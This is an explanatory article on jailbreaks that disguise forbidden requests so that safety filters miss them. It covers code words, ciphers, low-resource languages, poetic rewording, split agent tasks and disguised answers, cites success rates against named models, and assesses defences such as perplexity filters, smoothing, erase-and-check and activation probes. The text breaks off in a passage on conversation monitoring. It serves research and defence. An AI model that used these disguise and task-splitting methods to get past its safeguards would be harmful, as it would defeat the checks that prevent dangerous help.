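# Why safety filters miss forbidden requests put in harmless words, and how defences that read a model's internal states try to catch them

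## What does a safety filter check, and what does it mean to re-encode a concept?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing one step at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The companies behind them forbid some uses, such as help with building weapons. They enforce the ban partly by training the model to refuse and partly with safety filters, which are separate checks that block or allow requests and answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack through the prompt "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

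Some jailbreaks re-encode a forbidden concept, which means expressing it in other words or symbols from which the model can still recover it. If the replacement is an ordinary harmless word, a filter that checks words won't flag it, but the model behind the filter may still interpret the request correctly. How much gets through depends on what each filter checks and how the model processes words.

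### From words to activations

Before a model can work with text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Violin" might be one token, while a rarer word such as "luthier" may take two or three. Each token then gets a list of numbers called its activation, which contains several thousand numbers in a large model. At the start, the activation depends only on the token itself, so "seal" gets the same numbers in a text about zoos as in a text about wax.

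The activation then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer updates it. The most important part of the update here is attention. For every token, the model computes a set of positive weights, adding up to one, over that token and the ones before it. More relevant tokens tend to get larger weights. The model uses these weights to blend information from the tokens, then adds the result to the current token's activation. For example, in "the zookeeper fed the seal", the activation of "seal" takes in information from "zookeeper" and "fed", while in "the notary pressed the seal" it takes in information from "notary" and "pressed". After a few layers, the two activations of "seal" differ, although the token is the same.

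Attention in chat models runs in one direction, so the activation at a token can draw on earlier text but not later text. A story that gives a word an unusual meaning therefore affects only later uses of that word. Researchers also call activations internal or latent representations, and a safeguard that reads or changes them is a latent-space defence.

### An umbrella called a violin

A hypothetical service forbids all talk of umbrellas, and its filter rejects every message that contains the word "umbrella". A user writes that it was pouring when Ana left the office, so she opened her violin, held it over her head and walked home dry. On the way, a gust turned the violin inside out and bent two of its ribs. The user asks how to mend the violin.

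Any reader knows within a sentence or two, without being told, that Ana's "violin" is an umbrella, because it opens, keeps off the rain and turns inside out in the wind. The program compares the message with its list, finds no match and passes it on. "Violin" is the surface word and the umbrella is the hidden concept. Everything else is plain English with every word spelled correctly, unlike a message containing "umbre11a", which a slightly longer list would catch.

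If the operator adds "violin" to the list, the service will turn away a teacher who asks how often to change the strings and a parent pricing a half-size instrument, while the user with the broken umbrella can switch to "trombone". Blocking words associated with umbrellas works no better. Blocking "ribs", for example, would also turn away violin makers, who use the word for the curved sides of the instrument. Any common noun could serve as the next disguise, so the list would have to include much of the dictionary.

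People used euphemism and coded speech to evade moderators well before chatbots arrived. In August 2025 the Daily Dot reported that TikTok users were calling protests "music festivals" because they believed the platform's algorithm held back videos about protests, though it isn't clear that it did. This kind of coded speech is called algospeak. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define it as deliberately altering the surface of an expression so that people can still recover the meaning but automated moderation is less likely to.

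They also took 20 false statements about COVID-19, altered them in seven ways and to five degrees, and asked language models both to spot the falsehood and to restore the original words. With GPT-4o-mini, an average of 2.7 code words let half the statements escape detection, and every other method needed more changes. But the same model correctly restored a lone code word in only 40% of cases, and a disguise is no use to the sender if the recipient cannot undo it. The statements were only ten to fifteen words long, though, so they gave the model much less context than the example of Ana's walk home does.

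### Where a safeguard can sit

An operator can place a safety filter at several points between the user's message and the model's reply, and the filter has different information at each point.

The umbrella list is a token-level filter: it judges text by its words or their statistics, without working out what they mean in context. Real lists often match patterns instead of single words. The keyword blacklist in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for instance, consists of nine patterns for phrasing typical of known attacks. Statistical checks ignore vocabulary and measure how odd the text is. The usual yardstick is perplexity, for which Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give the standard formula:

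PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token t | the tokens before t) )

The sum runs over the n tokens of the message, and P is the probability that a reference language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, strings of near-random characters have high perplexity, and the filter blocks any message above a threshold. The method assumes that the text of an attack looks strange. Apart from the odd phrase "opened her violin", Ana's message reads like a very short story.

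A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless based on its meaning. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls on AI agents, gives Llama Guard as an example. Operators can use a guard model to check what goes into the main model, what comes out, or both, and *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) calls these checks input guardrails and output guardrails. An input guard receives Ana's whole story and could in principle reach the same conclusion as a human reader. An output guard receives only the reply, which gives some advice on straightening a rib and restitching the cloth, with "violin" wherever "umbrella" belongs. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. UNU's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, a lay summary of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ research, describes one that checks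 the answer while the model is still writing it.

Monitoring all traffic with a model about as capable as the main model could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A smaller guard model is cheaper but usually worse at understanding text, so it may miss a disguised request that the main model understands.

Another safeguard is the model's own refusal, which developers train using examples of forbidden requests. In principle this safeguard is the best placed, because the model that refuses is also the one that works out what Ana was carrying. But the model learns to refuse from examples, and NIST describes inputs that fall outside the range of its safety training but inside the range of its general training, so it can interpret them but does not refuse. A model trained to refuse ten thousand questions containing the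 word "umbrella", but none about violins in the rain, might behave this way. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider current refusal training too fragile to rely on alone.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) contrast two kinds of monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. A text monitor is a second model that reads what goes into and out of the first. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the first model's activations as it runs. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation and can score every token. At the word "violin", the probe reads the activations the model has built up for that word in that story. If they have moved towards "umbrella", the probe has a chance of catching what the text conceals. Experiments are needed to find out how far they move, and whether a probe trained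 on plainly worded requests recognises the result. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a chatbot from a supplier cannot normally add one. Google has deployed probes in Gemini.

Developers usually combine safeguards at several stages so that one failure does less damage, a practice the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth". *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a filter called Jev scores each prompt for harmfulness. The filter blocks the prompts with the highest scores immediately and sends the replies to those with middling scores for a second check. In one configuration it blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and 181 from the harmful part of a second collection, XSTest. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's harmless prompts,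 which resemble harmful ones on the surface. The model behind the filter refused only three more of the harmless prompts, so the filter caused nearly all the wrongful refusals.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Most studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks "judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviors". If 50 users disguise a forbidden question about mending umbrellas and ten of them get instructions, the rate is 20%. Some scales grade how complete and convincing each answer is instead of counting it as a success or failure.

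The word "judged" matters in this definition because the method of judging can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one attack, translation into languages with little training data, on 150 combinations of request and model. When any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack succeeded 144 times, or 96.0%. When a language model graded whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer, it succeeded four times, or 2.7%. Many of the replies counted as successes by the first method did not answer the request. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching can also mistake a helpful answer for a refusal, as it did in the Jev study with an answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

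The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try. Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. Comparing success rates from two studies is therefore of little use unless both use the same definition of success and allow the same number of tries.

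The corresponding measure for defenders is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard flags. Small percentages can mislead. Suppose the umbrella service receives 200,000 harmless messages a day and 1,000 of them mention violins. Blocking the word "violin" would stop all 1,000, yet the false positive rate would be only 0.5%. UNU reports a rate of 0.38% for an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, roughly one legitimate query in 260, and 0.05% for the later one. On a million harmless queries, those rates would produce 3,800 and 500 wrongful flags. The set of harmless examples used in testing also matters a lot. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* used ten, so a single wrongful block moves the rate by ten percentage points.

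A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, then replayed recorded attacks against the model. They estimate that the attacks' success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply.

Testing on recorded attacks, however, doesn't show how well a filter handles a person who changes their wording to get past it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Suppose the umbrella service blocks "violin" and tests itself on 50 old messages about Ana. None gets through, so the success rate is 0%. If a user who knows about the new rule then writes "trombone" 50 times, every message gets through and the rate is 100%. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against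 Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a related problem, hidden instructions in emails and documents. The researchers tried three automated attacks on eight defences, first with attacks built against an undefended model and then with attacks built against each defence. The adaptive version did as well or better in 16 of the 24 pairings. In the other eight, the non-adaptive version did better, and the researchers suspect that the defence had given the automated search poor feedback to learn from without making the model any safer.

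## Which documented jailbreaks hide a concept from the filter?

Besides calling an umbrella a violin, a user could re-encode it by writing in cipher, switching to Swahili, posing a riddle, or splitting the word in half for the model to rejoin. The table sorts the documented methods into six families, again using the umbrella as the forbidden concept. Attackers often combine several methods.

| Family | Text the filter receives | What the model must do | The umbrella in this disguise |
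|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | Ordinary words in ordinary sentences | Infer from context what a word stands for | "violin" |
| Ciphers and encodings | Strings that spell no known word | Decode the string | "vncsfmmb" (each letter moved one place along the alphabet) |
| Languages that safety training covered poorly | Normal prose in that language | Understand the language | "mwavuli" (Swahili) |
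| Metaphors and riddles | Fluent verse or prose | Interpret the image | "a roof that folds up" |
| Split requests | Scattered harmless fragments | Find the pieces and join them | "umb" in one place, "rella" in another |
| Disguised answers | A reply about something harmless | Keep to the code while writing | "First, dry the violin" |

### Hiding the request and hiding the answer

A disguised request has to get past the input guard and then the model's own refusal, and the model decodes it. If the answer is disguised, it has to get past an output guard, and the user decodes it with a code they chose. Ana's "violin" disguises both the request and the answer, because the model repeats the word in its advice. Other disguises cover only one of the two. For example, a user might ask in plain English how to mend an umbrella but request a reply that says "violin" throughout, which would be enough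 against a service that checks only replies.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested disguising the request and disguising the answer, separately and together, on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They used Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, on a small set of 32 forbidden requests. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to three (9%) when only the request was encoded, two (6%) when only the answer was encoded, and eleven (34%) when both were. Wei and colleagues argue that disguising the answer also makes the model itself less likely to refuse, because what it has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse.

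*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got around Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which judged requests and answers separately. The testers scattered fragments of a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, and they had the model write harmless words in place of chemical names. Some of the resulting answers, such as those in Base64, could be understood on their own, but others made sense only alongside the request that had set up the code. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request.

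Those substituted chemical names are code words, the type of disguise that gives a filter the least to detect. The paper gives no separate success rate for them. The Doublespeak study also uses code words in its requests, to examine how a harmless word takes on a forbidden meaning inside a model. Models don't always work out what a code word stands for, as the algospeak tests showed with short statements.

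### Ciphers

A model may answer a request written in Base64 that it would refuse in English. Wei and colleagues attribute this to "mismatched generalization", the gap between what a model can interpret and what it has learned to refuse. Its general training text includes plenty of Base64, but its safety training probably contains no inputs this unnatural.

This account implies that a model too weak to read the code should be safe from it, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly was. In the same test, it gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the requests, and 91% of its replies were neither an answer nor a refusal, because it could not follow the encoding. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap with other ciphers. Averaged over eleven subject areas, the most effective English cipher drew unsafe responses from GPT-4 72.1% of the time and from GPT-3.5 23.7%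 of the time.

Much of the effect must have come from how the conversation was framed, though, and not just from the encoding. One of Yuan's variants used no real cipher, only a conversation set up as if there were one. On questions about crime, it drew unsafe responses from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% to 73.4% for the real ciphers.

Developers can block a particular code. By October 2023, when another group tried Base64 on a later version of GPT-4, it worked on one of 520 requests (0.19%). The requests differed from Wei's, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a fall from 34% is hard to explain without some change to the model or its safeguards.

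New codes can always be invented, however, and stronger models can read more of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. The researchers then used 25 forbidden biology questions to test the jailbreaks against the classifier Anthropic had in service. Most jailbreaks almost never got through, but complex ciphers did in 52% to 92% of cases. These figures count every exchange the classifier failed to block, regardless of the answer's quality.

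### Languages

An English word list won't match a message in Zulu, and a model whose safety training was mostly in English may not refuse it either. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 forbidden requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of them in Zulu, compared with just under 1% in English. The study's better-known figure of 79% counts a request as answered if any one of four languages with little training data worked. Here too, the model's ability limited the attack. In Hmong, two thirds of the replies were neither a refusal nor a usable answer.

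That result no longer holds for GPT-4o, the only one of the stronger commercial models with comparable figures. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) gives its rates of unsafe responses in ten languages, which do not include Zulu. With no attack beyond the language itself, the model responded unsafely to 4% of requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili, 4% in Telugu and 8% in Bengali.

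Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are still less safe in some languages than in English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. None of the English responses was unsafe, while 35 of the 375 responses (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. A small guard model labelled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so the figures for individual languages are unreliable. The overall difference is too large to be due to chance. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also reports gaps in leading open models, and finds that requests adapted to local circumstances expose failures that direct translations miss.

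*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that guard models have expanded to more languages, and that one is now claimed to cover 17 and another 119. It adds that much of their training data is machine-translated from English, and that independent tests of multilingual guards have been less encouraging than those numbers suggest.

Researchers don't yet agree on what goes wrong inside the model when harmful requests are written in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that harmful and harmless requests in these languages usually remain distinguishable in the model's activations, using the same measure that separates them in widely used languages. On this view, the model represents the harm but fails to act on it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds only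 a weak connection between such requests and the patterns that mark harm in English. The findings may conflict less than the titles suggest, since the first study also reports that the signal can weaken or shift. Whether the signal is weak or missing matters for defences that read activations, because a probe can still use a weak one.

### Metaphors and riddles

A request in figurative language reaches the filter as correctly spelled, grammatical sentences that never name the forbidden subject. The model has to infer that subject from the imagery. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 forbidden requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to all 20 poems and OpenAI's GPT-5 to two. The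 researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse, which raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 8.1% to 43.1%.

Poetry is not a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses to 2.3% of the 1,200 requests in prose and 0.6% in verse, so poetry made it slightly safer. Smaller models from the same company tended to do better than larger ones, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that they may fail to understand the metaphors. If so, they are safe for the same reason GPT-3.5 was safe from Base64 requests, which it couldn't understand, and they would lose that protection as they improved.

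In April 2026 an overlapping team published a larger test. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote forbidden requests in five literary and scholarly styles and tried them on 31 models. The plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. Newer models were by no means immune, and the spread between them was enormous:

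| Model | Unsafe responses to rewritten requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0% |

Haiku 4.5 resisted verse almost completely but complied a quarter of the time here, so resistance to one style evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The larger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused more often than Haiku, the reverse of the pattern with poems. This shows that a model can understand figurative language well and still refuse.

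Two features of the test probably raise the rates. The language models that judged the responses had instructions to label doubtful cases unsafe, and an answer that discusses an allegory is more likely to be doubtful than an answer to a blunt question. Besides disguising the requests, the rewriting also gave the model an absorbing task, such as interpreting a text, and the model's tendency to complete the task may have competed with its tendency to refuse.

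### Requests in pieces

A split request reaches the filter as fragments, none of which is harmful alone. If all the fragments are in one message, the model has to find and combine them before it can answer. When Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023, GPT-4 answered 34% of the 32 forbidden requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 59%. The attack again failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow such complicated instructions. More recently, testers used a similar attack to get fragments past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which protected the much newer Claude Sonnet 3.7.

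A related method splits a job across separate requests, and the model never reassembles it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They built 253 harmful tasks and gave them to seven agents, first whole and then split into about six steps each, wiping the conversation between steps. Six of the seven, including agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, the same six refused only 5.5% to 16.6% and fully completed 43% to 68%.

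Three guard models that judged the steps one at a time classified about 97% of them as harmless, and most of them were harmless on their own. The steps combine only in the files and databases that the agent changes along the way. No single conversation contains the forbidden concept, in plain words or in code, so a probe may find nothing in the model's activations either. A defence needs to track a user's requests over time, and even that fails if the user spreads them over several accounts.

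### What a disguise costs

A model that has to decode a disguised request may answer it badly. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without any disguise, 32.3% under one attack that split the question into fragments and disguised the answer, and 49% under another attack of the same type. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only a little below the result under the first attack.

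Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and worked out how to measure it. The difficulty is that few people can judge whether an answer to a truly dangerous question is any good, and those who can should not be producing an answer key. So they made harmless questions forbidden. They trained or instructed models to refuse school mathematics, for example, then applied a jailbreak and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

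tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so that refusals don't count as mistakes. For Opus 4's scores, the formula gives a tax of (74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2, or 56%, for the first attack and 34% for the second.

Across eight jailbreaks, Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. A jailbreak's success in getting an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored the model's full accuracy, so safety training had not caused the loss. Most of the attacks reworded the question or added text around it. The clear exception was translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, which re-encoded the question and reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest mathematics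 problems by more than 40%. Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much accuracy as the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

A year later Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for stronger models. They ran their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, trying ten ways of asking for each and keeping the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with the longest thinking time allowed, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

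The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. With a cipher, much of the loss comes from failed decoding, and stronger models decode better. Nikolić's team tested no ciphers, and its largest model was well behind the Claude models of 2026. On this evidence, a defender can't count on disguise to spoil a current model's answers, though it still does some damage on hard tasks. In Zhu's tests, disguise did more damage on reasoning questions than on recall questions, and longer disguises did more than shorter ones. A preliminary trial on an agent's task showed an average loss of 40%.

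An average loss of 50% isn't a reliable second line of defence, because an attacker can choose an attack with a smaller loss. The two attacks on Opus 4 worked in much the same way, but one left the model 17 points more accurate than the other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find others that get past the safeguards and preserve even more of the model's ability.

One such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, already exists. It automatically searches for text that misleads the classifier when placed in front of a question. The question stays in plain words rather than being re-encoded, so the model has nothing to decode. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack got past Anthropic's classifier in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Versions that misled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce the quality of the answers any further.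 Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

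## Why do filters that look at words and their statistics miss these requests?

A word list always produces the same result for the same text. Suppose a message reads "Two of my violin's ribs are damaged. How do I mend them?" A violinist could send it about the instrument, and Ana could send it about her umbrella after telling her story in an earlier message. If the list blocks the message, the violinist is refused, and if it allows the message, Ana gets her instructions. No word list can get both cases right, because the messages are identical and only the earlier conversation differs.

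Giving the filter the whole conversation removes that problem, since the two conversations aren't identical. But a word list still can't tell them apart, because every word in Ana's story, including "pouring", "gust" and "violin", also turns up in honest messages from violinists caught in the rain. Telling them apart requires a program that follows the story.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, which check whether a text contains a given pattern, from semantic rules, which concern what it means. A text can satisfy every syntactic rule and still carry a forbidden meaning, because someone may have transformed it in a way that the reader can reverse. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) writes the condition for a reversible transformation T as:

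T⁻¹(T(x)) = x, for every text x

In the running example, T swaps "umbrella" and "violin" wherever either appears, and T⁻¹ is the same swap. The text loses no information, but checking it against the word list gives a different result. Reversibility doesn't guarantee that the model will understand the transformed text, which is why some ciphers fail.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that a filter which reads only a model's output has to permit everything or forbid everything. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a disguised text is as forbidden as the original if the user can undo the disguise. For any forbidden reply, some reversible transformation turns it into a permitted one, such as "First, dry the violin". The permitted reply doesn't show whether the user can reverse the transformation, so a safe filter must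 forbid it too, and the same reasoning applies to every other reply. This is a worst case, because it counts every conceivable code, however unlikely, and a filter that also reads the request may find the code there.

### Filters built for machine-made strings

Many statistical filters date from 2023, when researchers showed that a program could search automatically for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), usually produces gibberish. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attack a token-level jailbreak. A prompt-level jailbreak instead persuades the model in readable prose.

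A token-level attack is an odd, machine-made string. Token-level filters, which are a kind of check, can be very good at catching these attacks, but Ana's message contains no such string.

In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences, most of them designed for machine-made strings, to see whether they also stop attacks in fluent language. For each defence they wrote down the assumption it relies on, predicted the results if the attacks violated that assumption, and then ran the test. They used six open-weight models of moderate size and 100 prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources and supplemented with some of their own. They also tested attacks spread over several messages. Each of the audit's 13,800 records is a single run, so many repeat a prompt with a different model or setting.

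With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. The table gives the attack success rates for the five defences tested on single messages.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | It reads as strange text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |
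| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Blanking out words and refilling them breaks it | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Erase-and-check | It sits in a removable block at the end | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |

No defence gave consistent protection, but the smaller differences in the table mean little. A perplexity filter and erase-and-check can only block prompts, so neither can make a model more willing to answer. Yet Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. Those increases presumably come from chance variation between runs, mistakes by the judge or quirks of the implementation.

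The same doubt applies to the audit's most striking claim, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising its rate from 24% to 38%. By the paper's own test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the paper's table has 30 combinations of model and defence where such a gap could appear.

### Strange text

Perplexity is a poor guide to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", although they mean opposite things. "This film is goodd" means the same as the first sentence but has a perplexity of 1,045.

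In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records (100 prompts run on six models at five thresholds), although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The attacks were at least as predictable as ordinary prompts, so no threshold can separate them without also blocking most harmless traffic. Because the detector flagged nothing, it can't have caused Phi-4's drop from 24% to 11%. A companion rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the records and may explain part of the drop.

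Code words could raise the perplexity of the words around them, because a phrase like "opened her violin" is unlikely. But misspelling "good" as "goodd" raised the perplexity of its sentence more than sevenfold, so a threshold strict enough to catch one out-of-place noun would probably also catch many typing errors.

### Scrambling, rewording and refilling

Small changes can stop machine-made strings from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in such a string could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and runs them all through the model. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies amount to a jailbreak and returns one of the replies that match the result.

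They also derive a guarantee, on the assumption that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. If a is the probability that scrambling one copy breaks the attack, the vote blocks it with probability:

Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

Here t is the number of copies in which the attack fails, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time if a = 0.8, but only 3.3% of the time if a = 0.2. Voting therefore helps when scrambling works well on each copy and hurts when it works poorly. A later paper, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), develops a probabilistic version of the guarantee, but it still covers only attacks that add a string to the end of the prompt.

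A model can still follow a story that contains a few typing errors. If the story says that Ana "opemed her violin" and walked home dry, the model will still work out that she was carrying an umbrella. Pratap and colleagues expected *a* to be close to zero for role-play prompts for the same reason. Apart from the doubtful rise in Phi-4, they found no clear change in any model.

Semantic smoothing replaces the random characters with rewording. Ji and colleagues have a model rewrite the prompt in seven ways, including correcting the spelling, swapping in synonyms, translating it and summarising it, then take a vote on the replies. They reported strong results against machine-made strings and some readable attacks. In the audit, semantic smoothing allowed 192 jailbreaks in 1,200 runs, slightly more than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues explain that a rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning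 also keeps any attack that relies on that meaning.

That explanation is convincing for a faithful paraphrase, but less so for a summary. "The user wants to repair a broken violin" is a reasonable summary of Ana's message, but it drops the story that gave "violin" its second meaning. The model would then explain how to repair a violin, and the disguised request would fail. Ji and colleagues similarly say that a summary can remove fictional framing.

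Self-denoised smoothing blanks out some of the words, has the model fill the gaps and votes over several refilled copies. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tested it against attacks that had worked on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and found that it helped. In the audit, with 30% of the tokens blanked out, Granite's rate fell from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues argue that filling the gaps in a role-play prompt mostly rebuilds the role-play, because the remaining 70% of the text largely determines what is missing.

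With code words, refilling might help the defender. Given "she opened her ____, held it over her head and walked home dry", a language model will almost certainly write "umbrella". Filling gaps from context in this way would turn some disguised requests back into plain ones, though only in copies where the gap falls on the code word, and other mentions of "violin" may survive. The audit did not test whether refilling has this effect.

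### Erasing the end of a message

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence with a firmer guarantee, called erase-and-check. Suppose someone sends "How do I mend an umbrella?" followed by twelve tokens of gibberish that confuse the filter. The procedure checks the whole message, then removes the last token and checks again, up to a maximum of d removals. After twelve removals only the original question is left, and the filter catches it. In symbols, where P is a forbidden prompt and s is the added string:

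E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[filter(P)], for every s of at most d tokens

Each side is an average over a set of forbidden prompts, counting 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss. The defence therefore detects at least as many prompts with the added string as the underlying filter detects without it. Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues detected 92% of forbidden prompts, so the defence is guaranteed to detect at least 92% of them with the string added. About 97% of harmless prompts passed. The guarantee also covers odd tokens scattered through a message, but the number of versions to check then grows exponentially with d. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast classifier.

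The guarantee holds for Ana's message, but it gives no protection if the filter doesn't recognise the message as a request about umbrellas. No part of the message is an added string, so P is the whole text and the right-hand side is then zero. Removing words from the end doesn't help, because it leaves only the beginning of a story about a violin.

Pratap and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether they erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and for any given prompt the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. However, they count 91 successful jailbreaks among the 283 records in which every version was unsafe, which is puzzling because the published procedure should reject a prompt as soon as the filter flags one version. Their implementation may have worked differently.

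### Watching a whole conversation

The audit included a sequential monitor for requests split over several messages. It checks the conversation after each message and decides whether to stop it.

The monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested did not come with a fixed rule for adding up evidence, so they supplied one, a classical method called CUSUM:

G(i) = max(0, G(i − 1) + score(i)), starting from G(0) = 0

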